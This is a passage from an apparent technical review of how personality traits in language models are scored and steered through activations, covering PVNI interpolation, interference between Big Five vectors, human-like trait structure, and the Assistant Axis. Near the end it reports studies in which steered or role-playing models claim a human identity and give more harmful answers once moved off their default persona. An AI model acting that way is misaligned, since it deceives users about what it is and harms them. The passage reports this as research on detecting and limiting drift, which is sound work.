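 score = *s*(low) + *c* × (*s*(high) − *s*(low))

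A coefficient *c* of 0 means the neutral mean projects to the same point as the low mean, and 1 means it projects to the same point as the high mean. Multiplying all the activations by ten, or adding the same vector to each, leaves *c* unchanged, so PVNI doesn't have the problems with zero points and units that raw projections have.

Clipping keeps the score between the two ratings. If a model's neutral answers project beyond its high answers, with a coefficient of 1.36 for example, the score is the high rating. This hides how far beyond the high answers the neutral answers were. It also makes the score look more stable, because every prompt that lands beyond the high answers gets the same coefficient. A careful study would report the unclipped coefficient as well.

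### A score that depends on its anchors

Take the high mean (4, 2) and the low mean (1, −2) again, and suppose that the neutral mean is (2.5, 1). The difference between high and low is (3, 4), and the neutral mean is (1.5, 3) away from the low mean. The coefficient is

*c* = (1.5 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 16.5 / 25 = 0.66

If the judge gives the low answers an average of 10 and the high answers an average of 90, the score is

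10 + 0.66 × 80 = 62.8

so the model comes out as moderately extraverted.

Now suppose the researcher writes a stronger high instruction. The model's high answers become more flamboyant, their mean moves to (7, 6), and the judge rates them 95. The neutral answers are exactly the same as before. The difference between high and low is now (6, 8), and

*c* = (1.5 × 6 + 3 × 8) / (6² + 8²) = 33 / 100 = 0.33

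The score is 10 + 0.33 × 85, or about 38. An instruction unrelated to the model's ordinary behaviour has moved the model from moderately extraverted to moderately introverted.

This happened because the line became twice as long while the rating at its end rose by only 5 points. If ratings increased in proportion to distance, extrapolating from the first pair of anchors would give a rating of 170 at (7, 6), but the judge's scale stops at 100. Once the answers are close to the maximum rating, a stronger instruction can still move the activations but can hardly raise the rating.

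The same problem can affect comparisons between models, because PVNI scores partly depend on how well each model role-plays. Two models with identical neutral activations could score 62.8 and 38 only because one plays an extravert more vividly.

Like any projection, the score also doesn't depend on how far the neutral mean is from the line. A neutral mean of (−1.5, 4) also gives a coefficient of 0.66, and so the same score of 62.8 with the original anchors, but it is 5.6 units from the line, which is more than the distance between the high and low means. The neutral answers would then differ from both extremes mainly in ways unrelated to the line, so their position along it would mean very little.

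### How stable the scores are

Ma and colleagues tested PVNI on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared it with a 50-item questionnaire, a 120-item questionnaire, and open-ended questions whose answers the judge rated directly. They ran each method with ten sets of questions and again with ten role-play instructions.

The variants differed by method. For the questionnaires, the new questions reworded the originals, so "I have a vivid imagination" might become "I can easily picture detailed scenes in my mind". For PVNI and the open-ended ratings, the new questions were entirely different ones about the same trait, which is a harder test. The role-play variants added a line about having a consistent personality to the questionnaires, but reworded the high and low instructions for the other two methods.

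The table shows the extraversion scores out of 100, with the standard deviation across the ten sets of questions.

| Model | 50 items | 120 items | Open-ended ratings | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0 ± 11.2 | 70.8 ± 14.9 | 37.0 ± 24.9 | 60.2 ± 5.9 |

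PVNI varied least in all 30 combinations of model, trait and type of variant. Across the sets of questions, its standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 5.9 points, compared with 2.2 to 18.1 for the questionnaires and 0.5 to 24.9 for the open-ended ratings. The advantage was large for extraversion but sometimes tiny for other traits. For agreeableness in Qwen, the standard deviations were 0.68 for PVNI and 0.69 for the open-ended ratings. Both methods gave Qwen about 93 points, and scores that close to the maximum have little room to vary.

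PVNI's extraversion scores for the three models were up to 17 points apart, so its low variation on that trait did not come from giving every model about the same score.

PVNI ranks Mistral as the most extraverted model and Qwen as the least, though, while the open-ended ratings reverse their positions. Both methods use open-ended questions and the same judge. The open-ended averages are rather uncertain, especially for Mistral, so their order could be wrong. But PVNI's small standard deviations do not show that its order is right.

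Ma and colleagues also do not describe any variants of the neutral instruction, although its activations determine where the score falls between the anchors. Their experiment shows that PVNI is stable when the questions or the two extreme instructions change within the range they tried, but not whether it is stable when the neutral instruction changes.

### What the linear theory assumes

Interpolation is accurate only if equal steps along the line change the trait by equal amounts. Ma and colleagues support this condition with what they call a linear theory of persona vectors, which has two main assumptions.

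The first is that a trait score *g* changes in proportion to movement along the trait's direction μ, here a vector of length 1:

*g*(*h* + δ) = *g*(*h*) + *a*(δ · μ) + error, where |error| ≤ *L*|δ|²

Here δ is a small change to the activation, and *a* and *L* are constants. Most smooth functions are nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the assumption is reasonable for small changes, provided that μ is the right direction. But the permitted error grows with the square of the distance, so a step ten times as long can have an error a hundred times as large. PVNI draws its line between two extremes, which are far enough apart that the assumption guarantees little about the error.

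The second assumption is that training a model to have a trait shifts its activations by

Δ*h* = *c*(*h* · μ)μ + a small remainder

where *c* is now a positive constant rather than the coefficient from before. The theory's first result is that a persona vector has this form, which is the assumption again. The equation also has a strange consequence. If an activation has a negative projection, the shift moves it further away from the trait. And the assumption is about changing a model's weights, whereas PVNI only changes its instructions.

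Three theorems then cover adding trait vectors, subtracting them, and building a new trait from the Big Five. The last assumes that the five directions are at right angles, although Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they can be correlated. None of the theorems proves that the interpolated score matches the rating the judge would give the neutral answers. The open-ended ratings come close to testing this directly, and for extraversion in Mistral they differ from PVNI by 23 points.

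Other evidence about linearity is mixed. Blas and colleagues found that trait scores rose almost linearly with steering strength, which supports interpolation. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, argue that persona activations lie on a curved surface. They recorded activations from three models playing about 2,000 characters, and measured the distance between characters both in a straight line and along a path through the activations of other characters. They used these distances to predict which of two characters would behave more like a third. In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from straight-line distance were correct 62.1% of the time, and those from path distance 68.2% (chance is 50%). Path distance improved accuracy by 11 to 12 points for the pairs with the most curved paths, but by at most 1.5 points for the straightest quarter. Some of the overall gain came from rescaling the directions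 rather than from curvature.

Suppose that the activations for increasing levels of extraversion follow a semicircle from the low mean to the high mean. A model a quarter of the way along the curve would get a PVNI coefficient of 0.15 instead of 0.25, because the curve starts out almost at right angles to the straight line between the means. The path between the low and high poles of one trait may well be straighter than the path between two arbitrary characters, but researchers should check this for each trait.

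### Reliable scores and valid scores

A score is reliable if it stays the same when only irrelevant things change, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A program that gave every model 50 for extraversion would be reliable but not valid. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires stability but also calls for other evidence that a score reflects the trait, including evidence about whether the items cover the trait, how the respondent arrives at its answers, and whether the scores relate to other measures as they should.

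Reliability still matters because it limits how well a score can predict anything. Even if the outcome is measured without error, the score's observed correlation with it can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40, which can correlate with an outcome at no more than √0.40, or about 0.63. PVNI's stability may raise this limit, but the score's actual correlation with an outcome could still be well below it.

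Questionnaire scores can look reliable without being valid, because response bias can pass for consistency. In a human sample, average answers to normal and reverse-scored items correlated between −0.69 and −0.82 for the Big Five traits. For the models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also agreed more with its opposite. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, which would look like perfect consistency on a test without reverse-scored items.

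A trait direction can have a similar bias. Some of the low-extraversion instructions for PVNI ask for a character who speaks little or ends conversations quickly, so the low answers are probably shorter than the high ones. If the direction partly represents length, a model that writes long neutral answers will score as extraverted. Rewording the instructions won't reveal the problem if every version asks for a quiet character, because the score will stay stable despite being wrong.

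Researchers can also easily treat a projection as the truth once it has a name like "persona score". Karny and colleagues asked people to predict their chatbot's traits, compared the predictions with the projections, and concluded that people misjudged 11 of 15 traits. But they had tested the projections only against the trait levels that another model was told to write into the chatbot's instructions, not against what the chatbots said in conversation. The requested level explained 90% of the variation in the projections for the trait with the best fit and only 34% for hallucination. Where people's predictions disagreed with the projections, the people may have been right. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), which follows projections through a conversation, first tests how well they predict a separate ground-truth score.

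Agreement with a questionnaire would not be enough to validate an activation score, because the score could share the questionnaire's faults. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92.

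### Checks to run before using a score

A researcher could first vary the neutral prompt, comparing no instruction, a standard instruction to be helpful, and several neutral instructions written by different people. In the worked example, a small shift in the neutral mean, from (2.5, 1) to (2, 0), lowers the score from 62.8 to 45.2. The researcher should report the range of scores and how far each neutral mean is from the line, relative to the distance between the poles.

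The anchors should also be tested with milder and stronger versions of the high and low instructions. If the ranking of models depends on how extreme the instructions are, it isn't safe to publish. The researcher can also try intermediate instructions, such as asking for a slightly extraverted character, and compare the judge's rating of the answers with the interpolated score. Large differences would show that linear interpolation is a poor approximation.

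Another judge may rate the same answers differently. If a stricter judge that gives the high answers 70 instead of 90 is used, the score in the example falls from 62.8 to 49.6. *PERSONA* (2026) used judge models from three organisations to rate steered text, and their ratings were similar. As the steering strength rose from −1 to 2, all three judges' ratings of inventiveness rose from 40–43 to 95–97. One judge's quirks are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but judge models may share biases. The psychologists who reviewed Zhang and colleagues' sparse features often disagreed with the judge model, so it is worth having people rate at least a sample of the answers.

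The most important check is whether the score predicts behaviour in new situations. The questions used for scoring must differ from those used to test behaviour, or the two may agree only because they share the same content. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) keeps these sets separate when using activations to predict whether a trained behaviour will return. *FATE-5* (2026), which trains models to express chosen Big Five levels, uses different questionnaires for training and testing and also evaluates dialogue. For extraversion, the test could count how often a model asks users questions, or people could rate the advice it gives a nervous party guest.

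A correlation with behaviour shows only whether the score ranks models correctly. If every score is 20 points too high, the correlation stays the same, so the researcher also needs to compare predicted and actual levels. The test needs many models, or one model under many prompts, because three models can easily fall into the right order by chance.

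## Checking whether traits can be measured and changed separately

An extraversion score can predict a model's behaviour even if it measures something other than extraversion. Suppose a steering vector for extraversion raises a judge's rating of the model's extraversion by 2 points, but also raises its agreeableness rating by 2 points and lowers its neuroticism rating by 2. The vector may simply make the model more cheerful. Psychologists would say that such a vector lacks discriminant validity, because it doesn't distinguish its trait from the others.

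When one trait is changed, the others don't have to stay constant, because traits are correlated in people. In a sample of 94 people in *ActTraitBench* (2026), extraversion correlated at −0.44 with neuroticism and at 0.39 with conscientiousness. A side effect is therefore a problem only when it is as large as the intended effect or contradicts the correlations found in people.

### Angles between trait directions

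The cheapest check is to compute the cosine similarity between each pair of trait directions:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 numbers nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. The cosines that Bhandari and colleagues report in their 2025 study of layer selection are much larger:

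| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.37 | −0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.41 |
| Extraversion | | | 0.25 | −0.46 |
| Agreeableness | | | | −0.55 |

The neuroticism direction points away from the other four trait directions, which mostly point the same way. This overlap makes it harder to score traits separately. If an activation moves 10 units along only the extraversion direction, its projection onto the openness direction rises by 6.8 units, and a researcher who looked only at openness would report that the model had become more open.

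The angles between trait directions depend on the extraction method and the layer. Frising and Balcells used regression and found directions that were nearly orthogonal. In *ORBIT* (2026), the same pair of tone vectors is almost orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Researchers should therefore report the cosines between directions at the layer where they steer or score the model.

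Small cosines are also weak evidence that two behaviours are separate. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models towards seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, and measured each vector's effect on the other six behaviours at seven depths. Across the 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between the cosine and the side effect was 0.29. When Raj used absolute values for both, it was 0.04. The cosine therefore weakly predicts the direction in which another behaviour will move, but barely predicts how far.

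### A table of every effect

The more informative test is to steer each trait and measure all of them. For the Big Five it goes like this:

1. Steer the model up and down on one trait while it answers a fixed set of neutral questions.
2. Have a judge rate every answer on all five traits, without knowing which trait was the target.
3. For each trait, subtract the average rating under downward steering from the average under upward steering. This gives one row of the table.
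4. Repeat for the other four traits.

The diagonal of the table holds the intended effects and the other 20 cells hold the side effects. If the vectors are specific, the diagonal values should be large and the rest small, except where the traits also correlate in people.

The questions need to give every trait a chance to appear. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* therefore uses six kinds of prompt, from coding problems to angry customers. It builds a table for 67 behaviours in three models, using about 128,000 steered answers per model. For each pair of behaviours, the study fits a line to the judge's ratings at five steering strengths and keeps the slope only if it is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

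Between 33% and 50% of the pairs affected each other. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table. It ranges from terse answers to ones in which the model elaborates, explains and takes the initiative. A vector for almost any trait may move the model along this range, so a researcher who steers extraversion would need to check how much of the effect is just longer, fuller answers.

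Two traits can also have opposite side effects on each other. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects correctly for these pairs. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements reached 23%.

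In many personality studies, researchers measure only the trait they tried to change. *PERSONA* describes its Big Five vectors as orthogonal and reports an average of 9.60 out of 10 on PersonalityBench, practically the same as fine-tuning. But PersonalityBench rates each answer only for the target trait, so a vector that made the model more agreeable, open and calm all at once could get the same score.

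### Interference between the Big Five

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, filled in the whole table for Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, and tested whether making the vectors orthogonal would remove the side effects. They started from vectors built with the 2025 layer-selection method and adjusted them in five ways:

| Adjustment | What it does | Largest remaining cosine |
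|---|---|---|
| Partial | Removes half the overlap between pairs with a cosine beyond ±0.5 | 0.53 |
| Selective | Removes all the overlap between those pairs | 0.47 |
| Soft whitening | Shrinks the overlaps among all five vectors together | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the traits in order and removes each one's overlap with the earlier ones | 0 |
| Symmetric | Changes all five as little as possible until they are orthogonal | 0 |

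Soft whitening should have left some overlap, but it removed as much as the symmetric method did, and the two gave similar results. With the greedy method, at least one vector pointed the opposite way from the original, and steering Llama "up" on conscientiousness or extraversion lowered the trait by about 3 points. This looks like an accidental sign flip, which would be easy to correct, rather than a loss of the trait.

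GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5, so the largest possible effect is 4 points. These are the effects in Llama-3-8B after the symmetric adjustment, when all five vectors were exactly at right angles:

| Steered trait | Open. | Consc. | Extra. | Agree. | Neur. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **2.9** | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | **2.9** | −1.1 | 2.6 | −2.0 |
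| Extraversion | 1.9 | −0.4 | **3.0** | 1.3 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | **3.7** | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | −1.4 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −3.1 | **3.3** |

The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. Across the whole table, the average intended effect was 3.1 points and the average side effect, ignoring signs, was 2.2 points.

Making the vectors orthogonal barely reduced the side effects. Averaged over the five traits, the largest side effect in each row fell from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. The intended effects stayed about the same. In Ministral, the neuroticism vector changed neuroticism by only 0.7 points before the adjustment and not at all after it.

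The text also became less fluent. With the openness vector, Llama's fluency score dropped from 5.0 to about 4.4 out of 5 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the traits share components that the model needs for fluent writing. That may be right, but they took the 5.0 and 3.8 from their 2025 study, so other differences between the two studies could have contributed.

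The value in each cell appears to be an average over only eight to ten questions per steered trait, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little. The overall pattern is far too large to come from this imprecision.

### How orthogonal vectors can still interfere

Part of the answer is that making two vectors orthogonal to *each other* doesn't make either of them orthogonal to the other trait's *original* direction. Take two trait directions of length 1, *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The symmetric method turns each one outwards by the same angle:

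*a*′ = (0.95, −0.32) and *b*′ = (0.32, 0.95)

The adjusted vectors are at right angles to each other. But the cosine between *a*′ and the old *b* is about 0.3, so steering along *a*′ still pushes the activation towards trait *b*. For openness and extraversion, whose original vectors have a cosine of 0.68, the same calculation gives 0.37. The adjusted vectors in Llama kept 83% to 94% of the original signal, so it isn't surprising that they had much the same effects as before.

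Steering *a* without moving along *b* requires subtracting the part of *a* that lies along *b*, which gives (0.64, −0.48). Doing the same for *b* gives (0, 0.8). Steering along either vector leaves the other trait's projection unchanged, but the two vectors have a cosine of −0.6, so they are not orthogonal. Mutual orthogonality was therefore the wrong target if the aim was to keep the other traits' scores fixed.

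Even this would fix the projections only at the layer where the researcher steers. Later layers transform the activation, and they don't preserve right angles. If a later layer turned (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*, *y*), the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* accounts for these transformations to predict side effects without steering. The method uses ordinary text to learn a map from activations at one layer to those a few layers later, passes the steering vector through that map, and applies a probe for the other behaviour to the result. For the side effects predicted to be largest, the predicted direction was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

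The remaining overlap is in the behaviour and the ratings. Bhandari and colleagues (2025) quote a model steered towards low conscientiousness, which was asked how it would tackle an essay. Its answer starts with a plan to wing it and ends in panic: "I'll probably fail! Everyone fails at these things!" A judge could reasonably rate this as neurotic as well as careless. The study's instructions to the judge also list "positive affect" under extraversion and "negative affect" under neuroticism, so one cheerful sentence affects both ratings. Changing the vectors cannot remove this overlap, because it comes from how the traits are defined.

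This matters most to people who want to set several traits at once. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov et al., 2026) attributes the failure of simpler methods to interference between vectors, and proposes making the vectors orthogonal as part of a sequential procedure. But orthogonality alone won't make each vector change only its own trait, and the only way to check whether it does is with the full table of effects. The problem also occurs outside the Big Five. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) finds that vectors for five traits of an AI agent mostly act on one shared axis.

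### Do models relate traits as people do?

Some of this interference may come from how people describe personality. People who call someone kind tend to call them warm too, and a model trained on their writing could learn to associate the two traits.

*Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea. The researchers gave models personal stories and measured how likely each model was to describe the author with each of 100 adjectives, such as "energetic" or "bashful". They then applied singular value decomposition to a table of the log-probabilities, with a row for each story and a column for each adjective. The five strongest factors accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and each matched one of the Big Five. However, GPT-4 had written the stories from instructions that specified Big Five traits,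 so the models were recovering a structure that the researchers had put into the text.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, avoided this by using ratings from people. In an online quiz, 3.4 million volunteers had given 77 million ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters, each placing a character between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers removed scales about things like age, height and occupation. They then represented each remaining scale by a list of each character's average rating and correlated every pair of lists. If characters rated as brave also tend to be rated as loyal, those two scales have a high correlation.

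These correlations are very reliable. When the researchers randomly split the volunteers into two halves and computed the table for each half, the two tables correlated at 0.998. However, the correlations describe shared impressions of characters, not anyone's actual personality.

The researchers then built a matching table from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. Another model wrote ten everyday scenarios for each scale, in which people at the two ends would act differently.
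2. Qwen answered each scenario as five characters from each end of the scale, three times per character. One prompt told it that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning".
3. A judge model kept only answers that clearly showed the intended end. A scale needed at least ten for each end, and 385 scales passed.
4. The researchers computed a mean-difference direction for each scale at layer 20.
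5. They correlated every pair of directions, using the 3,584 numbers in each.

The result is two tables, each covering 73,920 pairs of scales, with a correlation of 0.77 between them. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the model's scales produced a correlation close to that.

Synonyms could explain some of this agreement, because a model could learn from a dictionary that "kind" and "caring" go together. The researchers grouped scales that people use almost interchangeably and dropped the pairs within each group, about a fifth of all pairs. The correlation fell only to 0.71, so most of the agreement concerns traits with different meanings.

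The match was closest for scales that describe obvious behaviour, such as empath versus psychopath (0.92), and poor for vague ones, such as Coke versus Pepsi (0.10). The median across the 385 scales was 0.80.

### The effect of named characters

When the prompt gave only the trait, Qwen often failed to play the trait's harmful end convincingly, and 18 of the 54 scales with a morally worse end didn't have enough usable answers. When the prompt also named a character, all 54 scales had enough.

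But the names may also have inflated the result. Geng and colleagues chose the characters using the same human ratings that they later compared with the model. If people rate the same villains as both cruel and cold, the model plays those villains for both scales, and the two directions will be similar partly because they come from the same characters. That would reproduce the human correlation even if the model did not represent cruelty and coldness as related.

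The researchers also ran the extraction without names. On the 220 scales for which every method worked, the correlation was 0.64 with the trait alone and 0.78 with both the character and the trait. The difference may come partly from better acting and partly from shared characters. The 0.64 is the safer estimate of how closely the relationships between the traits themselves in the model match those in people, and it is still high.

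### Competence and warmth

Two axes accounted for 59% of the variance among the 385 directions. The larger one (37%) runs from ignorant, lazy and vague to knowledgeable, diligent and precise. The other (22%) runs from cold, cruel and grumpy to warm, kind and cheerful. Psychologists found much the same two axes in 1968 when they asked people which trait words go together, and now usually call them competence and warmth. The procedure gave the model no information about how the scales relate, so the axes don't come from the procedure. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) also finds that probes can read warmth and competence from the layers of several models, and that warmth is easier to read.

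This helps explain why the Big Five traits interfere with each other. A plane can hold only two directions at right angles, so if the five trait directions lie largely in the plane of competence and warmth, they must overlap. For instance, agreeableness and low neuroticism would both point towards warmth. But the structure contains more than these two broad impressions, since the plane leaves out 41% of the variance and the scales still agreed with human ratings (0.61) after the researchers removed the larger axis.

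### Reading a character from dialogue

Geng and colleagues next tested the directions on a completely different kind of text, lines spoken by 256 characters whom the model hadn't played during extraction. Each character had at least 300 words of dialogue. They averaged the layer-20 activations over each character's lines, correlated that average with each of the 385 directions, and compared the resulting profile with human ratings of the character.

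The median correlation was 0.33 across all the scales and 0.40 on the 195 scales where the model's structure had agreed best with the human one. Michael Corleone of *The Godfather* had one of the highest correlations, at 0.77. The quotations contain almost no trait words, so the profiles must rest on how the characters speak.

A correlation of 0.33 is a real but rough match, and some of it may not be specific to the character. Most heroes are somewhat brave, clever and determined, so a generic hero's profile would correlate with many of theirs. The researchers' significance test doesn't rule this out because it only shuffles the traits. Comparing each character's dialogue with *another* character's ratings would address this.

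For 7% of the characters, the correlation on the better scales was negative. Geng and colleagues attribute this to characters whose way of talking doesn't match their personality. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly, so his lines scored as cold and selfish, while people who know the story rate him as warm. Aladdin talks cleverly and scored as studious. Denny Crane, a lawyer in *Boston Legal* whose mind is failing, speaks with great confidence and scored as focused and precise.

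The same difficulty arises when scoring a chat model from its replies. A model can give selfish advice in a warm tone, and a projection averaged over its words may mostly measure the tone.

### A map of personality or a personality

Qwen may agree with the volunteers because it has learned how people describe one another. Or it may have a personality of its own, organised like a human's, so that when it becomes warmer in its ordinary replies, it also becomes more forgiving.

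The experiment supports the modest reading much better, because the directions come from a model playing characters and the human data are impressions of characters. A novelist who knows that cruel people usually seem cold can write such a person convincingly without being cruel or cold. Similarly, the table of correlations shows how the model relates traits to one another, but not how strongly the model itself has any of them.

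On questionnaires, the differences *between* models don't follow the human pattern, though one might also expect them to if models had personalities organised like ours. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that the groupings of items that hold for people fit models' answers poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) finds five stable factors in models' descriptions of themselves, but none corresponds reliably to a Big Five trait.

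Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the differences between them. It seems to reflect partly how readily a model claims inner experiences and partly how far it gives socially desirable answers, neither of which is a Big Five trait. This evidence has the usual weaknesses of questionnaires, and models' behavior could still have a human-like trait structure even if their self-descriptions don't.

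The steering results give the stronger reading a little support, since changing one trait also changes others in the text the model writes. Some of these side effects match the human pattern, as when raising extraversion lowers neuroticism. But in Llama, raising conscientiousness lowered extraversion by 1.1 points, although the two rise together in the human sample from *ActTraitBench*. A steered model is also enacting a trait, so even a perfect match would mainly show how it portrays people.

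Geng and colleagues studied only Qwen and did not steer it, so they can't say whether it uses this structure when it writes. Researchers could test this directly by steering Qwen along some of the 385 directions, having people rate the text on the other scales, and checking whether the side effects follow the human correlations. To find out whether the structure also describes Qwen's own behavior, they would have to look for the same correlations in its ordinary replies, without the characters.

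## A model's default traits and where they come from

Steering and role-play make a model enact a trait, so to learn what a chat model is like by default, researchers have to compare its ordinary replies with a reference point. PVNI, the scoring method described earlier, uses the two extremes of a single trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues used hundreds of characters at once.

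### Placing the default among 275 characters

Lu and colleagues used three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive. Each role had five instructions, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, for 1,200 responses per role. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" To capture the default persona, the researchers asked the same questions with no instruction, or with a bland one such as "Respond as yourself".

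A judge model separated responses that fully played the role from those in which the model partly played it but still called itself an AI. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over each group, so one role could have two vectors, and each model had 377 to 463 in total. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors varied most. Four components accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

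The first component was very similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' alignments with this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components were less similar. In Qwen and Llama, for instance, the second ran from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, but in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

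The default persona was near the consultants' end of the first component, 0.03 from it on a scale from 0 to 1 covering all the roles. It was far less extreme on the next nine components, at 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end.

Some of this pattern may come from the half-played roles. They add variation in how far the model has dropped its usual identity, which is just what the first component seems to capture. A second measure leaves them out:

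Assistant Axis = mean(default) − mean(fully played roles)

At the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. The researchers recommend using this direction for other models, where the first component might be something else.

They repeated the analysis with vectors for 240 traits instead of roles. One end of the first component again had traits one would expect of an assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm), and the other end had traits that developers discourage (flippant, mercurial, bitter). The next table lists the traits whose vectors were most and least similar to each model's default activations.

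| Model | Most similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

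In Big Five terms, Gemma's default looks conscientious and low in neuroticism, while Llama's leans more towards agreeableness. The table ranks traits by angle, so it shows which traits fit the default best but doesn't measure how much of any trait the model has.

Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. The researchers picked 50 roles that the models normally play while still calling themselves an AI. When the unsteered Qwen was told to be a debugger and then asked for its name, it gave its own name and its developer's. When it was steered away from the default end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

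### Conversations that move a model off its default

To test whether models leave their default without being told to, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects and projected every reply onto the axis. The models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when discussing a user's emotional problems or the philosophy of AI and self-awareness. All three models tested drifted in this way, regardless of which of three models played the user.

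The user's latest message largely determined a reply's position. A regression on numerical summaries of about 15,000 messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the replies' positions, but only 10% of the variation in how far a reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near its default. It moved away when users demanded that it reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, asked for a distinctive literary voice, or confided something painful.

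To test whether a reply's position on the axis predicts misbehaviour, researchers gave Qwen and the other models an opening turn that set up one of the 275 roles, followed by one of 440 harmful questions. The position of the first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second replies, so it explained 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful replies were very rare when the first reply was near the default end. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default, but not what kind of character it has adopted. Because the experiment used role instructions to move the models, it is only indirect evidence about drift in ordinary conversation.

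The finding that coding keeps a model at its default may not hold for long sessions. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, some of them thousands of steps long. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. A model asked about programming languages might say it has no preferences after filler, but pick Python and explain why after a real session. A judge rated how assistant-like the answers were on a scale from 0 to 3, and in one long session 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points.

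The change often appeared by the first measurement and did not build up steadily. A shuffled session or someone else's session had a similar effect, so a shared history with this user was not the cause. Ding and colleagues scored only the text, and naming a favourite language is a mild departure. Their questions were also about the model itself, whereas the replies in the earlier experiment were about code. A model could keep its default manner while working and lose some of it when the subject changes.

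### Keeping activations within a normal range

Lu and colleagues countered drift with a method they call activation capping. Unlike ordinary steering, it changes only tokens that have fallen below a threshold τ on the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the minimum projection τ is 3. An activation of (4, 2) projects to 4, so the method leaves it unchanged. An activation of (2, 1) projects to 2, which is 1 too low, so the method adds 1 × *v* and gets (2.6, 1.8), which projects to 3.

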